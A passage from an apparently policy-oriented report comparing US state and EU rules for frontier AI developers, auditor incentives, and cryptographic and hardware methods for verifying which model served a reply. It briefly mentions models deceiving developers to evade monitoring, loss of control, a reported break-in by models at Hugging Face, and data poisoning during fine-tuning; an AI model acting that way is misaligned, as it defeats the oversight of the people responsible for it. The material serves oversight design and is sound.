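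With each new or substantially modified model, the developer publishes a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies, the developer also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally.

The developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if someone dies or is hurt as a result. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI could probably have argued that its models' break-in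 at Hugging Face did not qualify.

### "Trust but verify"

Supporters call this approach "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify*, a report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that governments risk locking in rules that don't work if they regulate too early, and risk serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better rules later. It relies on the companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, and on public bodies to verify the companies' claims.

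Some of the report's contributors have since joined organisations with an interest in the law. One writer is now at Anthropic, another is at the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser is at OpenAI. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also supports the reasoning, calling compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

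As written, SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. Officials review incident reports, and the Attorney General can sue a company that makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework. Employees who work on these risks can report dangers or violations to the Attorney General, and their employer may not retaliate. But the law does not let officials inspect a developer, test its models or send in an auditor. The ban on false statements also exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, which would probably have protected Anthropic's first, mistaken account of its security incidents.

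The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. A company at the $500 million annual revenue threshold takes in nearly $10 million a week. If skipping a review let it release a model a week early, and the model raised that week's revenue by just over a tenth, the extra revenue would exceed the fine for one violation. Most companies the law covers are larger, and a public lawsuit might worry them more than the fine.

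Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a first step. They want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. The law has a modest provision for updates. From January 2027, the Department of Technology will recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer, and it must consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered. Only the legislature can make the change, whereas in the EU the Commission can move the threshold.

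### New York's regulator

New York's law uses almost the same thresholds and duties. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, and gives that office the power to make rules. Large developers fund the office.

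The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe it happened. A developer must describe its practices "in detail" in its framework, wording that California's law does not include. A developer needs the office's agreement to send its internal-risk summaries less often than every three months. A large developer must also file a statement naming its main owners and its contacts for regulators, and renew it every two years.

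The Act doesn't require an outside audit, but the office could make this system more demanding than California's without a new statute. That will depend on the rules it writes and whether it hires people who can tell a thorough risk assessment from a thin one.

### Illinois requires an audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law on 6 July 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes it as very similar to California's and New York's laws apart from the audit, and says Illinois generally took the stricter version where those two differ. The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), sees the law as part of a shift away from relying only on what developers report about themselves.

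Starting in 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its section on frameworks and disclosure. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can forbid copying or note-taking.

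The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency.

Suppose a company's framework promises that two outside teams will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before the model is released. The auditor then finds that one team finished three days after release. The company has broken its framework, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation.

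If the framework promised only that the company would "consider" outside testing, the auditor might find nothing wrong. The law asks auditors to recommend better ways of ensuring compliance, but not to judge whether the company's thresholds are safe. The audit covers only one section of the Act, and incident reporting is in another, so an auditor could complete the required work without checking whether the company had reported every incident to the state.

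Illinois will not approve or register the auditors. They must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", although frontier AI still lacks detailed auditing criteria. They must also have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that had hired such specialists could probably qualify, and a developer will be free to choose the least demanding firm that qualifies.

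DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to an unredacted copy of the report. The company has to keep one for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, so the Attorney General might be able to obtain it in a lawsuit. But officials would first need to suspect something from the redacted version.

The first audits under the Illinois law may take a while to appear. DLA Piper says the audit requirement starts in 2028, and the Illinois General Assembly set no deadline for finishing an audit. DLA Piper says the rest of the law starts in 2027, but the General Assembly also delayed the duty to publish a framework until 2028.

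| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Who checks | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General | New office in the financial regulator; Attorney General | Auditor chosen by the developer; emergency management agency; Attorney General |
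| How often | Developer reviews its framework yearly and summarises internal risks about every three months | The same | The same, plus a yearly outside audit |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest civil penalty for breaking the framework | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
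| Protects whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |

### Stronger public powers in the EU

The EU regulates many of the same companies through the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial tests, but lets the provider do the evaluation itself. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model against theft.

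Companies can follow the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, to demonstrate compliance with the EU AI Act. A company that signs the Code's safety and security chapter agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test its model, in addition to its own tests. It can skip the outside tests if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched early and failed to find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, the company has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

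Few organisations can do such work, so companies may often use the second exception. Signing is also voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused and has to show compliance another way.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and to request access to the model, including its source code. The three American laws do not give state officials this power. The Commission still needs staff or experts who can carry out such an evaluation, but it doesn't have to rely on a redacted report from an auditor the company picked. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

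### Regulatory markets

A government could instead choose the verifiers and let them develop the tests. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out this idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves don't answer to the public. They propose that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy regulation from them.

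The government sets the outcome it wants. For example, it might require that fewer than one in 100,000 dangerous requests to a model result in meaningful help with biological weapons. Private regulators then apply for a licence by showing that their methods can achieve the outcome. Each AI company has to choose a licensed regulator, pay it and follow its rules. The regulators compete on price and on the quality of their methods, and the government checks their results and can withdraw their licences.

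These private regulators would decide which tests a model has to pass and what the company has to fix, whereas an Illinois auditor only checks whether a company follows its own framework. American laws and proposals use the term "independent verification organisation" (IVO) for a related but usually weaker role, in which a private expert body assesses AI systems.

A regulatory market could make oversight dynamic, which statutes rarely are. If researchers published a new method of getting past safety filters, a private regulator could add it to its tests that week and make its clients retest their models. One regulator might specialise in examining activations and another in monitoring models after release. If monitoring caught more failures, the government could expect the other regulators to match those results. The legislature would have to act only when it wanted a different outcome.

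This works best when the government can measure outcomes. Unlike air pollution or car accidents, AI catastrophes are too rare to compare one regulator's clients with another's. If ten developers each went three years without one, the government could be 95% confident only that the risk was below about 10% per company per year (3 divided by 30 company-years). A careless regulator's clients could have the same record. The government would therefore have to judge regulators by substitutes that might be poor, such as near-misses or how many deliberately planted flaws they find.

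### The risk of choosing the most lenient verifier

Competition can also favour lenient verifiers. A developer wants a certificate quickly and cheaply, and a verifier that finds fewer problems can issue one sooner and charge less. Credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay, are the usual cautionary example. American regulators gave official weight to recognised agencies' ratings, but the companies that sold the securities paid for the ratings, so an agency that was too strict could lose business to a rival.

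The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created after the crash of 2008, reported that Moody's gave its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities from 2000 to 2007. Of the mortgage securities that received that rating in 2006, 83% were later downgraded. Bad forecasts of house prices explain part of this failure, but the agencies also had little reason to look for problems that would have driven clients away.

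Supporters of licensed verifiers reply that the government would watch them more closely. A 2006 law barred the Securities and Exchange Commission from regulating the substance or methods of credit ratings, whereas a licensing body for AI could reject weak methods and withdraw approval. Whether the threat of withdrawal works depends on how often the body would carry it out. If lenient tests would bring a verifier $3 million a year in extra profit, and its licence is worth $20 million in future profits, leniency pays unless the verifier has at least a 15% chance each year of being caught and losing its licence. A government that inspected one verifier in ten each year would fall short of that chance, even if its inspectors never missed anything.

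The threat of closure also weakens if there are few verifiers. If three firms could assess frontier models and one did poor work, closing it would leave its clients to the other two, which might not have enough staff to take them on. Officials might decide to keep the bad firm open.

Another safeguard is to stop developers from choosing their own verifiers. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that tested this on pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Under the existing system, factories picked and paid their auditors, who reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates when the true share was 59%. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, rechecked some of their readings and later rewarded accuracy. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the plants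 polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much random assignment achieved alone. Also, nobody can recheck a judgment about a model's hidden objectives as reliably as an inspector can remeasure the smoke from a chimney. Still, the experiment is good evidence that the way a government organises a market for auditors affects what they report.

### What the states have enacted

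Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws on verifiers on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, expressly does not require any developer to undergo an audit or hire an independent verification organization (IVO), although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to the state's "new audit requirements". The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a voluntary framework.

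The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can apply to become independent verification organizations (IVOs). Applicants must show their qualifications and describe the tests and methods they plan to use. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical experts and can stay independent of the companies they assess. An IVO may charge those companies a market-rate fee, but the fee can't depend on the result of the assessment.

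The agency also has to write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, considering factors such as false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. Each IVO must report its methods and any relevant changes in its funding to the agency and the legislature every year. The agency must regularly review its criteria and revise them as technology and standards change. Working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will advise the agency.

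SB 813 lets the state approve verifiers and withdraw that approval, as Hadfield and Clark wanted, and includes a way to update the criteria. It leaves out the government's safety targets, so the state judges whether verifiers are competent without deciding how safe a model has to be. It also doesn't require developers to hire an IVO, so those with the most to hide can avoid one.

Developers might hire a verifier anyway to reassure customers or insurers, or to help defend a lawsuit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. The 2025 version of the bill would have given certified developers a legal defence against some injury claims. That would have given developers a much stronger reason to seek certification, but it would also have made a lenient verifier more harmful to victims.

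The final law also drops a proposed state commission on AI standards and safety and gives its work to an existing agency. As of January 2026, the bill would have created the commission, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). The commission was still in the bill's official subject line when a committee considered the bill on 1 July, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026).

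The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses lists Fathom as the bill's source, meaning that it proposed or sponsored the bill. Fathom is a non-profit that promotes IVOs, so it has an interest in how well people think they would work. California's law does not yet provide evidence for or against Fathom's claims about this, because the agency still has more than a year to write the criteria.

The second law, AB 1405, regulates a wider group of auditors. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must create a public registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. SB 813 defines such an audit as one that assesses the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney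 General.

Registered auditors may not take an audit if they have an interest or relationship likely to impair their objectivity. They also may not seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft would have made them wait 12 months after the audit, but the legislature dropped this rule. Auditors can now accept a job with the company as soon as the audit ends, unless other rules prevent it. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the requirements because the state's accountancy board already supervises them.

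Registration will let the public identify an auditor and know where to complain, but the digest mentions no test of competence. Designation as an IVO under SB 813 is meant to provide such a test. A customer who sees a registration number on an auditor's advertisement could easily confuse registration with designation.

Connecticut is trying verifiers on a small scale. Its AI act became law on 27 May, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* (2026). The Connecticut General Assembly's analysis of the bill (2026) describes a pilot in which the Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five organisations. The pilot is meant to test whether private verifiers can help ensure compliance with the state's AI and data privacy laws. A public policy institute will evaluate it and make recommendations.

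The pilot could provide evidence that the debate lacks, such as whether different verifiers reach the same conclusion about the same company. But it is aimed at compliance with state law in general, so success with a hiring program would not show that the same organisations could assess a frontier model. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) protects frontier developers' employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk, with civil penalties of up to $1,000 per violation.

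Virginia has only ordered a study. Its law, SB 384, directs officials to evaluate whether an IVO system would be feasible and what effects it would have, according to DLA Piper.

### Federal proposals and state laws

The proposal closest to a compulsory market is the "Great American AI Act", a federal discussion draft. DLA Piper reported in July 2026 that two members of Congress, one from each party, had released it. The draft would require large frontier developers to hire IVOs to audit them, and the federal government would license and oversee the IVOs. A discussion draft comes before a formal bill, and federal AI legislation was still stalled as of 10 September, according to MLex (2026). Newsom and major AI companies were both pressing Congress for national standards.

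Federal politicians have also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Donald Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and asking for draft legislation to override them. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the administration needs a court or Congress to block one. The governors of New York, Connecticut, Illinois and California signed AI legislation after the order.

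SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and all three states can let developers meet some or all of their state duties by following an equivalent federal rule. California and New York mainly require the federal rule to include equivalent incident reporting. Illinois also requires it to include independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's own. The licensed audits in the Great American AI Act might meet that requirement. If a federal law required only disclosure, developers would still have to hire an auditor in Illinois unless Congress expressly overrode the state's law.

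## Proving how a model was run without revealing it

Customers can't tell from an auditor's published summary whether the model answering their questions is the one the auditor tested. Comparing hashes helps only if the developer hashes the files its servers run. To save money, a company could show the auditor's program the approved file and serve its customers something cheaper. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists common ways of doing this, such as switching to a smaller model when demand is high, rounding the weights more coarsely, dropping the earlier part of a long conversation, or cutting the model's reasoning short. If a provider does this only occasionally, customers are unlikely to notice from the text.

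Anyone with the weights and the test questions could repeat the test and compare the answers. But the developer wants to keep the weights secret, and the auditor wants to keep the questions secret. The user has neither, but wants to know that the reply came from the tested model.

### Trusted hardware

One solution is to run the test in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor that neither side can look into, even if one of them owns the machine. The processor encrypts the computation's memory, so the server's administrators cannot read the weights or change the result during the test.

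An outsider needs evidence that the TEE is genuine and is running the right program. The processor provides it through attestation, a procedure that Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, explains. The outsider sends the machine a random number. The processor hashes the software it loaded at the start, then signs a statement containing the hash and the random number. The outsider checks three things:

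- that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer
- that the hash belongs to an approved program
- that the random number is the one they sent, so the machine cannot be replaying an old statement

The hash is useful only if someone has read the program it identifies, because a TEE will attest even to a program that gives every model a perfect score. Outsiders also have to trust the manufacturer, since whoever controls the signing keys could sign a false statement. Researchers have broken several kinds of TEE, so the reliability of an attestation depends on the hardware and firmware that produced it.

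### From the test to the user's reply

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) uses TEEs to connect a test result to the replies that users later receive. The auditor and the regulator first agree on the test questions and on a program that gives them to the model and marks the answers.

The developer may have to shrink the model to fit it into the TEE, usually by quantising it (storing each weight with fewer bits). When the TEE starts up, it creates a pair of encryption keys and attests to the public one. The developer checks the attestation and encrypts the model so that only this TEE can decrypt it. The program inside the TEE then quantises the model, hashes both versions and publishes an attestation that the quantised version came from the original.

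For the test, a fresh TEE starts in the same way. The developer uploads the encrypted model and the auditor uploads the encrypted questions and marking program, so neither sees the other's secrets. The TEE runs the uploads in a sandbox, in case either side has hidden malicious code in them, and releases only a single overall result. A score out of 500, for example, has 501 possible values, so it could leak at most about nine bits of information about the weights. The TEE then signs a statement linking the hashes of the model and the test to the score, and publishes it in a public log.

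Suppose the log now contains an entry giving a model a score of 96%. A user who wants a reply from that model connects to another TEE, which downloads the entry. The developer loads the model, and the TEE hashes it and shuts down if the hash doesn't match the one in the entry. The user sends an encrypted prompt and gets the reply with a signed statement linking the model, the prompt, the reply and the score. If the reply turns out to be dangerous, the user can show a regulator that the audited model produced it.

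Schnabl and colleagues propose publishing the TEE's basic software and build instructions, so that anyone could rebuild the software and get the same hash. The parties could also repeat the steps on TEEs from several manufacturers. A user could then trust the result if at least one manufacturer was trustworthy, but the weights and the questions would be less safe, because any one broken TEE could leak them.

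The preparation step's attestation shows how the quantised model was made from the original, but not that the two behave alike. If the auditor tests the quantised model and the company serves the original, the score applies to a slightly different model from the one the user gets.

### What TEEs cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, a TEE service that runs on ordinary processors (CPUs) rather than the graphics processors (GPUs) companies normally use to run AI. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, quantised to 4 bits per weight. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic language.

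The prototype processed 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the unquantised model on a GPU. At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the TEE and eight minutes on the GPU. The model in the TEE answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the lower score to the quantisation and to a difference in how much text the model could take in at once. The TEE doesn't seem to have caused it, since the same quantised model scored 52.6% and 48.6% on CPUs without one.

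In their introduction, they put the cost at 21.7 times that of GPU inference (running a trained model). Their price table implies about 48 times, because 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the TEE and $0.12 on the GPU. The lower figure compares the GPU with CPUs without a TEE, on which the same work cost $2.61. Adding the TEE multiplied the CPU cost by 2.2, mainly because it needed a larger machine to give the model the same four processor cores.

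GPUs with TEEs avoid most of this cost. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version that used them to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary inference, but later measurements of the overhead of running a model in a GPU's TEE are much lower. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek and Copik (2025) measured a 4 to 8% loss in throughput (tokens processed per second) on Nvidia's H100. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a loss on the newer B200 of about 1 to 3% with well-configured software and 30 to 40% with standard inference software. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low figures, but they published the high ones too.

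At the prototype's GPU price of 12 cents per 100,000 tokens, a 3% loss of throughput would raise the cost to about 12.4 cents, and a 40% loss would raise it to 20 cents. Moving data in and out of a protected GPU is slow, so the loss is largest when the GPU has little to compute. On the H200, *EnclaveX* (2026) found a high penalty for short inputs and small batches, which are groups of requests that the GPU processes together. The penalty fell as inputs and batches grew. An auditor would therefore lose less throughput by sending hundreds of questions at once than by sending them one at a time.

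Model size is also becoming less of an obstacle. In 2025 Schnabl and colleagues noted that a model in a TEE could not be spread over several GPUs. Asad and Grunseid's measurements include the overhead of encrypting traffic between B200s, so a model can now be spread over several GPUs within one machine. The largest commercial models are still much bigger than those in some of these tests, such as the models of 7 and 30 billion parameters in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026).

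### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

Someone who doesn't want to trust a chip manufacturer can ask for a mathematical proof. The developer publishes a commitment to its weights once. With each reply, it proves that a model with the committed weights produces that reply to the given prompt. The proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing else about the weights.

Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. A language model spends most of its time multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a developer claims that multiplying matrices A and B gives C. The verifier could repeat the multiplication, but it is quicker to pick a random list of numbers r and check whether

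A(Br) = Cr

For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the full multiplication takes about 69 billion small multiplications and the check takes about 50 million. If any entry of C is wrong, the check misses the error at most about once in two billion tries, provided the verifier uses a suitable kind of arithmetic and draws each number in r from two billion possibilities.

In this simple version, the verifier has to see A, B and C. Modern proof systems use similar random checks to reduce a claim about the whole run to a claim about a few values, which the verifier can compare with the developer's commitments. In a zero-knowledge proof, the developer masks these values with random numbers. The developer can derive the verifier's random choices from a hash of everything it has committed to so far, so the two sides don't need to exchange messages and anyone can check the proof later.

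The proof must also cover steps that aren't multiplications, such as rounding. The developer can do this by showing that each input-output pair is in an agreed table. This takes a lot of computation because there are so many steps. For a 16,384-token text and a 32-billion-parameter model, Solberg (2026) counts about 600 billion committed values and 700 billion table lookups in *Sable*.

### The latest costs

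Proofs have become much faster to generate since 2024, when a system called zkLLM could take up to 15 minutes to prove one inference on a model with 13 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), published on 2 November, introduced a prototype called FlashProve. Anthropic suggests it could help users detect when a routing service has secretly substituted a cheaper model.

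FlashProve's proofs hide the weights and are about 18.8 MB each. Anthropic demonstrated it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model that uses 16 billion of its roughly 400 billion parameters for each token. According to Solberg, one H100 proves about 111 tokens a second in batches of 24 passages of 1,024 tokens each, so a batch takes nearly four minutes. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. Song gives a similar range of 71 to 93 times, relative to the time a model takes to process a prompt, which is usually less per token than the time to generate a reply.

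By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the most likely continuation of the passage. An optional mode checks every token of a stored reply by a looser standard. Neither mode checks the random choice among likely tokens that chatbots usually make. If a provider cuts a reply short, the proof still passes.

Solberg's own system, Sable, covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the decision to stop. On a single GPU, Sable proved 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds. Across the models and text lengths Solberg tested, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens. A 4,096-token proof costs about 6.4 cents, and a verifier can check it in 19 seconds on one CPU core.

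Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, however. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, and therefore intends Sable for open models. The proofs are also large, at 106 to 477 MiB.

Few companies would pay 40 times as much for every reply, but an auditor needs far fewer proofs. If the provider made a substitution in 0.1% of replies, 3,200 random checks would probably expose it, and at Sable's price they would cost about $205. The provider would have to commit to its replies before the checks. It should also be unable to predict which users will ask for a proof, or it could send everyone else to a cheaper model.

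Zero-knowledge proofs hide the weights from the auditor, but they don't hide the auditor's questions from the developer, because the developer has to run the model on them. A developer that has already committed to the weights can't change the model in response, but it can train the next version on the questions. TEEs hide both the weights and the questions. Computing on encrypted questions would also hide them from the developer, but Bicakci describes the best-known method as too slow for language models by several orders of magnitude.

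### Proving a slightly different model

Proofs of this kind require exact arithmetic on whole numbers. Companies normally run models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation, so the result can change slightly with the order of the operations or the number of requests in a batch. A tiny difference can change one word, which can change the rest of the output. FlashProve and Sable therefore replace the original model with a version that uses only whole numbers.

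The replacement is close to the original but not identical. On a standard set of Wikipedia text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B ranked the same next token highest as the original did at 86.3% of positions. Its versions of two newer Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school maths. According to Solberg, FlashProve's highest-ranked token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

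Song objects that customers don't use the whole-number version of the model. An honest provider that ran the ordinary version would sometimes be unable to produce a proof, because the two versions had chosen different words. The provider could instead serve the whole-number version to everyone, which would make the proof relevant but require replacing the software it normally uses to run the model. The auditor should then test the whole-number version too.

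### Checking random paths through a run

A cheaper approach is to prove only a small, random part of the run. In Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the provider first commits to the model's weights and later, for each reply, to all the activations computed along the way. The verifier then picks a random value in the output and traces a random path back to the input, one layer at a time. At every stop, the provider opens the committed values, and the verifier checks that

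a = φ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ)

where a is the activation at that point, a₁ to aₙ are the activations that feed into it, w₁ to wₙ are the weights on those connections, and φ is a fixed function that belongs to the model's design.

The verifier follows a whole path because a single check at a random point might fall in an early layer, where related models often compute nearly the same things, and miss a substituted model. Anchuri and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version and found that the average difference between their activations grew from about 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last. A full path must pass through the later layers and ends at the user's prompt, which the provider cannot change.

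On Llama-2-7B, the provider needs 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the activations, whereas zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof on the same computer. The new proofs are larger, about 3.4 MB compared with 183 kB for zkLLM, but the verifier can check one in about 12 milliseconds.

The method gives up some security for this speed. Anchuri and colleagues show that it detects a provider who actually runs a different model and submits that model's activations. Their attempts to forge activations that would match the right weights also failed on all of about 3.5 million paths. But these were particular attacks, and a more careful cheat could change very little. If the provider alters one value in a layer of 4,096, a random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of passing through it, so the verifier would need about 12,000 paths to have a 95% chance of detecting the change. Anchuri and colleagues leave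 security against arbitrary cheating on language models as an open problem.

This makes the method better at catching providers who save money on many replies than at catching sabotage of a single reply. The method also reveals some weights and activations to the verifier, so a developer with a secret model might let only an auditor bound by confidentiality use it.

Song's FlashProve-Next, a project independent of Anthropic, tries to combine random checks with zero-knowledge proofs. The provider runs its normal floating-point software, records intermediate values, and then proves that randomly chosen pieces of the computation are correct within a stated rounding error. At the default settings, the guarantee covers only large-scale cheating, and a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Lowering this limit to a tenth of the computation would make proving take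 about 6.6 times as much work. In one test, a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU, so the method is still a long way from commercial use.

### Checking how a model was fine-tuned

A proof about one version of a model does not cover the version the developer fine-tunes from it. An auditor might want evidence that the developer started from the tested model and trained it only on the declared data. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, designed a system called AFTUNE for a similar case, in which a customer pays a cloud company to fine-tune a secret model on the customer's data.

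AFTUNE divides the training run into a grid of blocks, with the model's layers along one side and the training steps along the other. A single block might cover four layers over eight steps. During training, the provider stores the values at the edges of each block and sends the customer their hashes. After training, the customer chooses some blocks, and a TEE recomputes them from the stored starting values. If the provider skipped some of the work and invented the results, the starting values of at least one block will not lead to its recorded end values.

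The TEE recomputes only small blocks, so it never has to hold the whole model, and the provider can train on ordinary GPUs. Recording and hashing the values made training take 11 to 28% longer for Qwen3-14B and 18 to 36% longer for Llama-3.1-8B, depending on block size. Storage is a bigger burden, at roughly 180 to 300 GB for every 2,048 training examples with Qwen3-14B.

The recomputed values will rarely match the recorded ones exactly, because different processors round differently. AFTUNE therefore measures the difference relative to the recorded values and accepts anything below a threshold. The threshold must be loose enough for honest providers to pass, but if it is too loose, a dishonest provider can hide small changes within the permitted error.

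Jin and colleagues tested whether this would let an attacker plant harmful behaviour during training. Doing so required changes to the weights orders of magnitude larger than normal rounding errors, so the TEE would detect them. AFTUNE can also check ordinary replies, but less reliably in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that many AI systems use. In that format, some changes that altered the model's output were no larger than normal rounding errors. With 32-bit numbers, the rounding errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, so such changes could be detected. Jin and colleagues therefore treat 32-bit numbers as the minimum for checking replies, which would require many providers to change how they run their models.

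The chance of catching a provider depends on how it cheated. In calculations for Llama-3.1-8B, checking 5% of the blocks has an 87% chance of detecting a provider that skipped a quarter of the training steps. If the provider poisoned 10% of the training data, checking a random 20% of the blocks has only a 36% chance of detecting it. Checking 10% of the blocks where the data enters the model raises that chance to 98%. An auditor therefore gains a lot from deciding beforehand which kind of cheating matters most, as long as the provider doesn't learn of the decision before it has sent the hashes.

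Cryptographers are working on proofs of training that do not need a TEE. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for a 512-token challenge, on models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. At 130.6 seconds each, proving 2,048 challenges one after another would take about three days.

### How the methods compare

| Method | What it proves | Who or what the verifier must trust | Cost | Largest model tested |
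|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE on CPUs: Schnabl and colleagues | This model got this score on this test, and wrote this reply | The TEE's manufacturer | About 48 times the price of GPU inference | 8 billion parameters, quantised |
| TEE on GPUs: Asad and Grunseid and others | An approved program ran the model | The manufacturers of the CPU and GPU | 1 to 8% of throughput if well configured; 30 to 40% with standard software | 30 billion in the H100 benchmark |
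| Zero-knowledge proof: Anthropic | The committed whole-number model prefers this next token | Cryptography and the proof software | 70 to 95 times | 400 billion, using 16 billion per token |
| Full proof without zero-knowledge: Solberg | The committed whole-number model wrote this entire reply | Cryptography and the proof software | 41 to 50 times; 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens | 32 billion |
| Random paths: Anchuri and colleagues | The provider probably didn't use a substantially different model | That the provider has no better way to forge activations than those tested | 5.8 milliseconds to commit; 3.4 MB per proof | 7 billion |
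| Recomputed training blocks: Jin and colleagues | The chosen parts of the fine-tuning followed the agreed procedure, within rounding error | The TEE's manufacturer | 11 to 36% more training time, plus storage | 14 billion |

The overheads are not strictly comparable, because each group used different hardware, models and baselines, but they differ enough to guide a choice. Random paths and TEEs on GPUs currently have low enough overhead for a company to attach evidence to every reply. Full proofs make more sense for occasional checks, or for a verifier with good reason to distrust the hardware, such as a government checking chips in another country.

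### What a valid proof leaves open

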